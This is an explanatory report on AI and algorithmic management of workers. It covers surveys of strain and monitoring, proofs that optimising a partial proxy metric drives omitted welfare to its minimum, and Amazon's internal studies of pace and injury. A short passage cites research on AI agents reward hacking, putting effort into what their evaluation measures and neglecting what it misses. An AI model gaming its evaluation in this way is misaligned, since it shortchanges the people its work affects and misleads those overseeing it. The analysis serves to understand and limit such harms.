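# How AI systems that manage people should weigh welfare left out of their metrics

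## What an AI system that manages people does, and what its metrics leave out

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace, or monitoring, scoring or disciplining workers. The term came into use with ride-hailing and delivery platforms, whose drivers and couriers may never meet a boss. It now also applies to warehouses, shops, hospitals, banks and call centres, where software and human managers share the supervision. An AI supervisor is any automated system that schedules, directs or evaluates people, from a rostering program to an agent that runs on a language model.

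Employers mostly buy these systems to raise output, cut costs or speed up service. The systems' decisions also affect how tired workers get, whether they can plan a week ahead and how steady their pay is, but the metrics the systems optimize seldom include those effects. It is hard to decide how much weight the effects should get, and then to give them that weight in a way that someone outside the firm can check.

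### One shift at a grocery depot

Take an evening shift at the depot of an online grocer, where workers walk the aisles with handheld scanners and fill customers' orders. The depot is a composite. But every step after the forecast has a counterpart among the fifteen uses of management software that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, lists in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

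| Step | Input | Decision | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Past orders, day of the week, promotions, weather | How many orders to expect in each quarter of an hour | Forecast error |
| Set the roster | The forecast, contracts, stated availability, wage rates | Who works which hours | Staffing cost per order |
| Assign tasks | Waiting orders, shelf locations, each worker's position | Who fills which order | Walking distance, orders out on time |
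| Pace the work | Time allowances per item, times of recent scans | How many seconds the next item may take | Items picked per hour |
| Score the worker | Scans, errors, gaps between scans | A score or rank for each person | Percentage of the target rate |
| Flag the slowest | Scores over a shift or a week | Whose name goes to a supervisor, or who gets an automatic warning | Number of workers below target |

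These steps supply data to one another. Tonight's scan times can be used to set next month's time allowances, which the rostering program then uses to calculate the fewest people needed. A firm that can forecast its demand for each quarter-hour can also buy labour in quarter-hour blocks. *Job Quality and Digitalisation* describes how, in workplaces that schedule this way, a continuous working day breaks up into short, irregular periods of paid time with unpaid gaps between them.

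### Objectives, constraints and omitted welfare

A metric is any number the firm records about the work. The objective is the quantity the designers built the system to raise or lower. Items picked per hour is only a metric while it just appears in a weekly report, but it becomes the objective once the firm sets the pacing software to raise it. A constraint limits the system's choices, and a hard constraint is one the system may not break for any gain in its objective, such as a maximum number of picks per shift. Omitted welfare is any part of a worker's wellbeing that the system's decisions affect but its objective does not include.

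Suppose two rosters would both cover tonight's orders. The first costs €4,000 and gives one picker two short shifts with three unpaid hours in between. The second costs €4,010 and gives her one unbroken shift. A program that minimizes staffing cost, with no constraint on split shifts, will choose the first, and would do so even if the saving were ten cents, because it assigns her three unpaid hours a value of zero. The depot manager may know that split shifts are miserable, but that won't change the roster unless someone includes it in the calculation or overrules the result.

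Much of what goes missing in this way is familiar to specialists in occupational health. Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, reviewed 39 publications for a group of eight national safety institutes. They list faster work, lost autonomy, isolation, dehumanisation and invasions of privacy among the hazards, and anxiety, depression, fatigue and accidents among the consequences. For the depot, the main kinds of omitted welfare are these:

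- Injury, whether from a single accident or from the same reach repeated thousands of times. Many countries oblige employers to log injuries, so figures exist, though slow damage to backs and shoulders often reaches the log late or never.
- Fatigue. Employers record hours and breaks as a matter of routine, and tiredness itself much less often. Tools that track fatigue or alertness do exist, but the OECD found European firms less willing to adopt monitoring that gathers health information than monitoring of working time or speed.
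- Control over time, meaning notice of shifts, the chance to refuse or swap one, and a break when the body needs it. The rostering program already holds much of the raw data, such as how late each roster came out and how often it changed. Turning that into a figure that anyone watches is a separate step, and no routine calls for it.
- Income stability. Payroll records would show how much a worker's pay swings from week to week, but the usual reports add up what the firm spends.
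- Privacy. Firms generally treat it as a legal duty that they either meet or breach, and have no running measure of it. Meeting the duty leaves the rest of this list untouched: Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law while imposing unreasonable targets and unfair schedules.
- Dignity, for instance not having to account to a scanner for a trip to the toilet. A staff survey may pick up some of this once a year. Operational data hold almost none of it.

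Even injury, the best-measured item here, is rarely part of the system's objective. The pacing software uses only the pick rate, which updates with every scan, while the safety officer logs injuries after they happen.

### How common these systems are

Ipsos surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms for the OECD between June and August 2024, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*. They worked in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States, at workplaces of twenty or more people. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so a firm whose only tool is a digital time clock could count.

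The countries differ far more in how firms use the tools. According to Stan, 67% of the American firms use software that sanctions poor performance, compared with 4% of the European firms and 1% of the Japanese. About 72% of American firms use software to time how fast people work, compared with 15% of European firms, and 55% use it to monitor the content and tone of workers' calls or messages, compared with 6% in Europe. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The OECD's own brief is more cautious, and lists employers' and workers' attitudes, and talks between the two sides, alongside the law as possible reasons why firms avoid the more intrusive tools. A worker in an American depot is much more likely than one in a French depot to receive an automated penalty for a slow hour, though the headline figure counts both firms as adopters.

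Managers see some of what the metrics leave out. In OECD interviews, 27% of managers whose firms use the tools said they had observed inadequate protection of workers' physical or mental health, and 28% could not say clearly who was accountable for a wrong decision.

EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to. The figures come from the October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, a poll for the European Commission. The poll asked about both technologies in one question, so the 42% includes firms that only use AI to answer customers' emails. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%, compared with 36% for performance monitoring and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the firms interviewed, but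 these figures can't all be shares of all firms, because the 47% for customer service is higher than the 42% that use the tools at all. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives them as shares of the firms that use the tools, which would mean that about 15% of all the firms monitor performance with them.

In the same poll, almost half of companies said they did not trust automated systems in staff matters. Some 90% said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automatic. But people may have less control than these figures suggest, because the poll's definition includes tools that make recommendations and leave the final decision to a person. A manager who approves the suggested roster every Friday without reading it counts as a human decision-maker. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025),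 concluded that most current systems assist managers rather than replace them, but often intensify work.

Workers give different numbers from employers, and two large surveys of workers differ from each other. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of them, AIM-WORK, interviewing 70,316 people across all 27 EU states by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of workers get their rosters automatically and 21% their tasks. Only 5% said a device sets their speed, and 7% said they could lose shifts automatically if their rating fell too low. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, ran the other in 2024 and used it in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026). In that survey, 19% of employees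 said software tracks how well they perform, 18% said it assigns their tasks, and 10% said it sets their hours.

The gap between 24% and 10% for working hours is probably partly due to wording. AIM-WORK's interviewers asked about rosters "automatically allocated" through a device such as a smartphone, and a worker who merely reads the roster in an app might well say yes. No single percentage is very reliable, but the surveys do establish that software directs or evaluates tens of millions of people in ordinary jobs, and that harsher uses, such as setting the pace or cancelling shifts, are still much rarer in Europe than scheduling.

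### Work intensity, strain and exhaustion

Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management report higher demands of almost every kind, especially having to do more work in less time. They are also more likely to have job strain, which means that the demands of their job exceed the resources it offers, such as autonomy or support. Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and wellbeing. Among workers with job strain, those under such monitoring reported slightly more exhaustion and work-family conflict. Automated task allocation made no difference to strained workers on these measures, and automated scheduling may have helped them slightly.

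According to the AIM-WORK data, about 2% of workers, or three to four million people, face everything the researchers asked about at once: digital tracking of their movements and device activity, and direction and evaluation by software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues compared them with workers who use digital tools but face little or none of this. After adjusting for country, sector, occupation, age and several other characteristics, they found that stress was 0.18 standard deviations higher in the heavily managed group and autonomy was 0.30 lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) These differences are modest. Most of the variation in stress is between people in similar jobs, and the full statistical model accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

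Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) later used the same data to study individual practices. They found less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress among workers under algorithmic management. Algorithmic management was most strongly linked to lost discretion and faster work where software directs how people carry out tasks and how fast, and the link grew stronger as more practices were combined. This does not fully agree with Eurofound's result, which singles out monitoring. In the first AIM-WORK analysis, office workers whose devices were tracked and whose performance was scored by software were no more stressed than the comparison group. Part of the disagreement may be because Eurofound did not treat pace as a separate function and the two teams measured different outcomes.

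Studies of American and Nordic workers point in the same direction as the EU-wide surveys. American workers under heavier electronic monitoring report more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe speed and more injuries, according to the Equitable Growth report *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). *Computer in command* (Foundation for European Progressive Studies, 2024), a survey of over 6,000 Nordic union members, links algorithmic management to heavier workloads and more stress.

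These surveys do not prove that the software causes the strain, because they compare different people at one time. Hard work may instead lead employers to adopt pacing software, since those whose depots already work at full speed have the most to gain from it. The jobs also differ in other ways, such as pay. Before adjustment, the most heavily managed AIM-WORK workers earned about half a standard deviation less than the comparison group. Adjustment eliminated this pay gap but only reduced the stress gap from 0.23 to 0.18. This is some evidence of a real effect, but adjustment removes only measured differences. Respondents also report both the software and their own stress, and people who are fed up with a job may be more likely to notice how closely they are watched. In the other direction, the surveys understate the strain by missing workers who have already left because they could not stand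 the pace.

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another paper from the AIM-WORK data, finds the harmful associations almost exclusively in central and eastern Europe, with broadly neutral results in the west. It attributes the difference to labour market institutions that protect western workers. This explanation is plausible, since several case studies show German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a firm, limiting what employers may monitor. If it is right, the harm the same software does depends on local labour protections, and an EU-wide average describes very few workers accurately. The surveys give good reason to suspect that close monitoring and machine-set pace harm workers. To show cause, researchers need workplaces where the system changed and the work otherwise stayed much the same.

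### Three kinds of software

These surveys sort tools mainly by what they do and give little detail on how they work. The OECD notes that management tools need not use AI at all, and a Eurofound literature review, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, also groups simple rule-based programs with systems that learn from data. The difference between the two can decide which rules apply, since the EU's AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, and it also affects what anyone can do about welfare the metrics omit.

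Fixed-rule software follows instructions that a person wrote, such as sending a warning to any worker who falls below 90% of the target three times in a week. An inspector can read the rule, and the firm can change it in an afternoon.

A learned optimiser estimates from past data how long tasks take or how many orders will come, then searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on its objective. Because nobody writes the plan, it may contain a punishing combination of shifts that no manager would have thought of. Reading the code will not reveal this in advance, so an inspector has to examine the optimiser's decisions.

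A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary prose, reads messages from staff and acts through other programs, such as the rostering tool. Because of its training, it might give weight to a picker's message about a sore wrist even though no metric covers wrists. It might also weigh the same message differently the next day, so an instruction to "respect rest breaks" is not a hard constraint. To make it one, the firm has to build the limit into the rostering tool, so that a roster without the breaks cannot go out. Many workplaces will combine all three kinds of system, with an agent that calls an optimiser whose output must then pass fixed rules.

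A firm or a regulator can protect welfare that the objective leaves out by imposing hard constraints, which forbid certain treatment of workers no matter how much it would raise output. A firm can also use a worker's choices or stated rankings to fit a learned preference model, a statistical model of what the worker wants, and add its estimates to the objective. Or the system can escalate a decision, passing it to a human with the power to change it, as European law already requires for some decisions about platform workers.

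## Why optimising a partial metric uses up what it omits

The rostering program in the depot example chose a split shift to save €10. One such choice gives one person a bad evening. The larger worry is that a system which searches for savings every week will find every trade of this kind, and will stop only when there is no omitted welfare left to take. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens. Its running example is a feed of recommended content, but the mathematics applies to a warehouse with little change.

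Models for allocating and scheduling work commonly don't explicitly optimise wellbeing. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025), which builds a model for assigning work to financial-services staff, calls this a key gap in existing models.

### The model and its two theorems

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and would like more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person gives a machine a proxy, an objective that stands in for everything she cares about but counts only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. In the depot, the attributes might be output, recovery and control over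 hours, and the shared resource is the workers' time and stamina.

If this process settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound (Theorem 1).

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the proxy includes output but not recovery, and the process has settled with recovery still above its lower bound. Reducing recovery slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to produce slightly more output. The proxy would rise, because it includes the extra output but not the lost recovery. The process could therefore still reach a state with a higher proxy, so it had not settled.

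Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this result "may not even be suboptimal". If the lower bound on recovery is a generous legal minimum, ending there could be fine. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the result is certain to be bad, and there are two:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact, which here means closed and bounded.) This holds, for example, when value and resource use each add up attribute by attribute, every attribute has at least some minimum resource cost per unit, and the value an extra unit brings for the resource it uses shrinks towards zero.
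- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound.

Under these conditions, for any level of value, however low, there is some lower bound on the omitted attribute at which fully optimising the proxy leaves the person at or below that level. This holds for any optimisation algorithm.

### A worked example

Let x be output and y be recovery, neither of which can be negative. They share the limit x² + y² ≤ 100, and the true value of a shift is x + y. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same sum-of-squares limit for the four attributes of their content feed.) The depot starts with an output of 6 and a recovery of 8, for a total value of 14, and the firm sets its software to raise x.

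| Output | Most recovery possible | Total value | Recovery lost for the last unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.00 | 14.00 | – |
| 7 | 7.14 | 14.14 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 14.00 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 4.36 |

The first extra unit of output raises total value because it reduces recovery by less than one unit. Total value peaks at about 14.1, where output and recovery are both about 7.07. After that, each extra unit of output reduces recovery by more than one unit, and the last reduces it by more than four. The software still continues to (10, 0). A manager who looks only at output would see it rise by two thirds, while total value has dropped from 14 to 10.

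Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sensitivity measure identifies the turning point. An attribute's sensitivity is the value of a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the resource that increase uses. Here it is 1/(2x) for output and 1/(2y) for recovery. At the start, these are 1/12 and 1/16, so shifting effort towards output helps. The two are equal at the peak, and beyond it recovery has the higher sensitivity.

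If a hard constraint keeps recovery from falling below 6, the software stops at (8, 6). This is worth 14, which is far better than 10 and slightly below the peak. Theorem 1 still applies, with the lower bound raised from 0 to 6. Workers therefore get exactly the minimum, so whoever sets it in practice sets the normal working conditions.

The floor on recovery does not protect other goods that the metric omits. Let z be control over one's hours, with x² + y² + z² ≤ 100 and a true value of x + y + z. Start with output and recovery both at 6 and control at about 5.3, for a total of 17.3, and keep the floor of 6 on recovery. The software can still raise output to 8 by reducing z to zero, which lowers the total to 14. Without the floor, the total would have fallen to 10, so the floor is worth having. But it also means that every extra unit of output has to come from reducing control over hours,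 when some could otherwise have come from reducing recovery.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the problem disappears if the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, because any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true value. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. Real-world limits on pace and hours face the same difficulty.

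The sum-of-squares example understates the possible damage because recovery in it can't fall below zero, whereas people can build up a sleep debt or permanently injure a shoulder. Suppose recovery can be negative and is at most 10 − x²/10, where x is output. At an output of 10, recovery is 0 and the total is 10. If the lower bound on recovery is −30, the software pushes output to 20 and the total falls to −10. If the bound is −80, output reaches 30 and the total falls to −50. Only the lower bound on recovery limits the loss, which illustrates Theorem 2.

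### The older economic version, and the case for weak incentives

Economists have studied a similar problem in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argue that it will lead them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. Production workers paid per item may let quality slip or take poor care of the machines.

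In this model the worker does the reallocating, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's the machine does. An AI supervisor can cause both kinds of reallocation at once. It trims the slack between tasks, and the score it gives each picker is a reason to rush lifts that need care or to stop helping a new colleague.

Suppose one task is measurable and the other is not, and the worker does some of each. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

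α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured effort. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit of measured effort she adds, and it is derived from her costs of effort. If the two kinds of effort are worth 10 and 8, and each extra unit of the first displaces half a unit of the second, the best reward is 10 − 4 = 6 per unit of measured effort. If it displaces a whole unit, the best reward is 2. Noise in the measurement lowers the best reward further if the worker is risk-averse.

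The best rate can also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-repair contractor whose job is worthless without some unmeasured work, such as attention to detail. They assume that he is willing to work a certain number of hours without extra pay, and that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. If he gets any bonus for the measured task, such as finishing on time, he spends all his time on it. With a flat fee he doesn't mind how he splits his hours, so he splits them as the customer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as a reason flat wages are so common even where employers have good measures of output.

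So a firm can add welfare to the objective, protect it with limits, or push less hard towards the measured goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system that pursues a flawed objective causes a catastrophe. It proves that limited optimisation can still do better than the starting point, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. In the worked example, this would mean stopping near an output of 7. The theorem shows only that a suitable objective and degree of optimisation exist, which doesn't help a depot manager find either.

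The parallel with flat wages is also incomplete. A picker on a flat wage may still lift carefully, out of habit or to protect her back. A rostering optimiser has no such habits or concerns, and weakening its objective only slows the loss of welfare unless something else in the system helps it recover.

Language-model agents may fall somewhere in between, because their training can give them some tendency to look after people. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents and allow for this by making the agent's behaviour depend partly on its evaluation and partly on how far it has internalised what its designer values. If the evaluation accounts for 80% of the agent's motivation, a quality that the evaluation misses keeps 20% of its proper weight, so it gets too little effort, though not necessarily none.

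### When leaving welfare out does little harm

Theorem 1 applies only when every loss of welfare frees up something the system can turn into output, and often a loss frees up nothing. For example, if the forecast is ready on Monday, sending pickers their roster that day costs no more than sending it on Friday, so the software gains nothing by making them wait or by sparing them the wait. It may pick any of the options that cost the same, and a saving of a few cents is enough to change its choice. In such cases, leaving welfare out of the metric is harmless mainly when a person has chosen a good default and changing it wouldn't improve the metric.

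A badly organised depot can also raise output at first without reducing recovery. Suppose it starts at (5, 5), well inside the limit, because pickers keep queuing in the same aisle. Better routing could raise output to about 8.7 and leave recovery at 5. A firm that reports more output and no extra strain after installing new software may be right about that stage, but once the depot reaches the limit, raising output further reduces recovery.

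Some welfare raises output. Economists call two tasks complements when effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other, and substitutes when it raises that cost (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). With complements, the fraction in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is negative, so the second term adds to the best reward and strong incentives become more attractive. Rest can work in a similar way. Suppose that in an eight-hour shift a picker handles 100 items per working hour, plus 20 more per hour for each hour of rest. With no rest she picks 800 items. With an hour and a half she picks 845, the maximum, and a system that has learned this relationship will schedule that much. But she might much prefer two hours, which would bring the total to 840. She does not get the extra half hour, because the system adds rest only until more would reduce output,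 here by five items.

The harm from optimising a metric also depends on how the metric errs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a metric as the true goal plus an error, and examines what happens to the goal as one selects for ever higher scores. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising, even though its correlation with the metric fades. In the paper's other case, the error is occasionally enormous and large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, so selecting for high scores drives the goal towards its minimum. In a depot, choosing the fastest methods may do no harm if exceptional pick rates mostly reflect skill, but it will if the record hours are the ones in which people skipped safety checks.

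### Sick leave, turnover and the planning horizon

Employers can reply more directly that wearing out pickers makes a firm pay for sick leave, cover, recruitment and training, so the firm's objective already includes their recovery through those costs.

That is partly true, and the worked example can show to what extent. Suppose the firm maximises x + wy, where w is the share of each lost unit of recovery that the firm bears as a cost.

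| Share of the loss the firm bears (w) | Output | Recovery | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 0.25 | 9.70 | 2.43 | 12.13 |
| 0.5 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

A firm that bears half the loss avoids most of the damage, though its workers still get much less recovery than would be best. Bearing only a tenth makes almost no difference. The share a firm bears depends on sick-pay rules, how easily it can replace people, and who pays for a worker's bad shoulder after they leave.

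Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of equipment supports the same conclusion. When workers use a machine that belongs to the firm, strong rewards for output lead them to neglect its upkeep, because the firm bears the loss in value. In a depot with pacing software the roles are reversed, because the firm decides how hard to work the worker's body and much of the wear never appears in the firm's accounts.

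Counting welfare at too low a rate is a general problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report an objection from Neth, who discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). He objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out altogether. Cross and colleagues then studied proxies that count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximising such a proxy leads to an efficient state, where no attribute can rise without another falling, but they prove that there is always a proxy of this kind that leads to the worst of the efficient states. In their example, a restaurant's software values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely. The proof doesn't show how likely a firm is to choose such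 rates.

A short planning horizon makes the rate worse. Suppose a faster pace earns the firm €40 a week per picker but causes half the pickers to quit after six months, at €3,000 each to replace. Over 26 weeks, the gain is €1,040 per picker and the expected cost is €1,500, so a program that plans half a year ahead would reject the faster pace. A program that plans one week at a time would accept it, because each weekly calculation includes the €40 gain but leaves out the later resignations.

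The program's weekly objective needs to include the cost of the extra resignations that this week's pace will cause later, here about €58 a week. Adding the depot's average turnover cost would not help, because the average is the same whichever roster the program picks. To estimate the cost of the extra resignations, the firm has to link scan data to departures many months later. For agency staff, whom a firm can often replace by making a phone call, even a correct estimate might be close to zero.

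### Where real workplaces depart from the model

The model has one person who values everything and a machine that serves her badly. In a depot, the employer gets the output and the workers do the recovering. In the first table, (6, 8) and (8, 6) are both worth 14, so they are equally good by the model's measure, but moving from the first to the second takes two units from the picker and gives two to the firm. Higher wages might make up for the picker's loss, but even if they don't, the objective may still be exactly the one the employer wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave how to combine several people's preferences to future work, and without some way to do that, nobody can say that (10, 0) is a mistake rather than a transfer from the picker to the firm.

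Lower bounds also differ. In a real depot, they come from law, contracts and the point at which people walk out. Theorem 1 therefore suggests one way local protections could produce the regional differences in the AIM-WORK data.

The model's machine also optimises without limit towards a fixed objective. In practice, forecasts are poor, managers override rosters and firms revise their targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement, provided that the system wastes nothing, conditions change slowly between reviews, and each new objective includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. The last condition is hard to meet for a firm that adjusts its pick targets every week but asks staff about their welfare only once a year.

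Finally, a system can only trade away what it controls. Pacing software can cut the seconds between picks, and a rostering program can fill a free evening with a shift, but neither can change the weight of a crate. If the model describes workplaces at all well, harm should be greatest where the software controls something workers need, taking it away raises the metric, and neither a limit nor a cost to the firm prevents this.

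## Pace, discipline and injury in warehouses

A robotic warehouse nearly meets all of those conditions. The software controls the time between a worker's reaches, shorter gaps raise output, and the United States has no federal ergonomics standard limiting how short those gaps can be. Amazon is the best-documented case because several of its internal studies of pace and injury have become public.

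Most of what outsiders know about those studies comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The committee's majority staff, under chairman Bernie Sanders, wrote it as a case against Amazon. Workers gave the staff more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and 135 people gave interviews. Amazon produced 285 documents, nearly half of them training material for first-aid staff, and no emails. The committee staff reconstructed Amazon's research from a few internal papers and testimony in a legal appeal, and never had the raw data.

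### How the warehouse sets the pace

A picker in a robotic warehouse stays at one station. Robots bring her tall containers of goods, called pods, often one straight after another. A screen shows her which item to take. She finds it, scans it, turns and drops it in a bin, then repeats this for the next item. Stowers do the job in reverse, putting items into the pods.

Amazon measures this work in items per hour, which it calls the rate, and in seconds between scans, which it calls takt time. Workers told the committee they were expected to stow up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. At a machine that seals small parcels, the expected rate was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, that comes to 5,400 parcels. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports lower picking rates from workers' online discussions, with just over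 200 items an hour for new starters and 420 in peak season.

Committee staff who toured one warehouse saw timers that restart with every scan. A worker elsewhere had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over his whole shift. The average included any time he spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine, so it did not distinguish rest from idleness.

Longer gaps count as idle time. In one record from a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, a worker had 48 idle minutes in a morning and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes and gave him a written warning for the other 34. The manager made that decision, but the software had identified the idle minutes and shown them to him.

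Slow workers can also get a write-up. Each week, Amazon compares workers with others who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. The system sends write-ups automatically. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is rare. In 2020, a worker also had to be below half the expected rate to get a write-up, but the committee could not find out whether that condition still applies. If it doesn't, speeding up protects a worker only if her colleagues don't speed up too, since there is always a slowest 5%.

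Amazon denies having fixed quotas. In its published reply to the committee, it says it bases expectations on what each site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and so asks only for what the vast majority already show they can do. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that the targets are impossible. But a pace most people can keep up for a week may still injure their shoulders over two years, and a target based on what people achieve will tend to rise when they work faster.

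The scanners also miss much of the work. Cheon and Erickson spent two years following three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people, most of them in their twenties. Volunteers from online forums may not be typical, but they knew the system well. They said it closely tracks receiving, stowing, picking and packing but does not record restocking a station or clearing empty bins. One interviewee who trained newcomers had to enter a code by hand so that the computer would not record her as idle. Several had learned how the tracking worked from colleagues or by searching online, because nobody had told them on their first day.

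### What Project Soteria found

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, injury rates in Amazon's warehouses unexpectedly fell to 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, and tested which of 42 variables explained the fall. The variables included staffing, order volume, the weight people lifted, disciplinary write-ups and earlier injuries.

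Injuries rose most clearly with the number of orders at a site, the items each worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. People who had been hurt before were more likely to be hurt again. But the team's recommendations concerned two policies that Amazon had hurriedly changed that March.

One was discipline. Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates in early March 2020 and paused automatic write-ups for slow work two weeks later. Soteria concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries. It also found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work, and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause.

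The other was time off. Between early March and the start of May, workers could take unlimited unpaid leave. For an average full-time employee, Soteria estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time, paid or unpaid, cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. When Amazon seemed to be considering a cut in unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26, the team warned that reported injuries would rise by 25%. (The 15% figure alone would imply a rise of about 16%, so the warning must have rested on something more.)

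Soteria asked Amazon to keep discipline paused while research continued and to test new time-off policies at a limited number of sites. Leadership rejected both requests. According to the August 2020 paper, leadership wanted more detailed proposals that would reduce injuries without slowing work or delaying deliveries. The team then began to study how far rates could rise without increasing injuries. It also proposed writing up only the slowest 3% of workers. Amazon adopted that threshold when it resumed discipline in October 2020 but later returned to 5%.

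Soteria called its work a causal analysis, but it had no experiment to draw on, and discipline, leave, staffing and orders all changed within weeks in March 2020, which makes their effects hard to separate. Workers with sore backs could stay at home, which may have prevented injuries or may only have kept them out of the log. An undated Amazon paper on job rotation gives another explanation for the time-off result, which is that people who have used up their leave may be more prone to injury whatever job they do.

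The doubling after a write-up has a similar weakness. Suppose a picker's wrist begins to hurt. She slows down, falls into the bottom 5%, receives a write-up and reports the injury a week later. The records would show a write-up followed by an injury even if the write-up had no effect on her wrist. But fear of a second write-up might have made the injury worse by keeping her at a pace she could no longer manage. Soteria's figures cannot show how often each happened.

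### The rotation pilot and the slower pods

Between April and June 2021, Amazon tested a change that Soteria had proposed at a warehouse in Washington State. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, joints or the back) fell by 50%. The average pick rate dropped at first, from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start.

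The loss of output was temporary, so if that result held more widely, rotation would have little lasting effect on output. The case would then resemble the badly organised depot in the previous section, where better planning raises output without cutting into anyone's recovery. But the pilot covered only one site for three months. A warehouse with 1,400 workers and seven recordable injuries per 100 workers a year would have about 25 injuries across all jobs in that time, so halving the strains among pickers could mean a difference of only a handful of cases. Amazon considered eight more sites for 2022, which would have provided much better evidence. The company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, though the committee found no evidence that this grew out of the pilot.

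In 2022 Amazon's Soteria team again found that injuries in robotic warehouses rose with the pace of work, and recommended slowing it by leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new pod reached a station. Amazon's head of workplace safety at the time had already asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to check Soteria's work.

### Core AI's counter-study

Core AI analysed data from May 2020 to March 2022 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Faster workers had fewer injuries, and those who averaged 250 items an hour were injured little more than half as often as those who averaged 100. The team found no statistically significant evidence that working faster caused injuries. It recommended against the trial of slower pods, and Amazon then dropped the trial.

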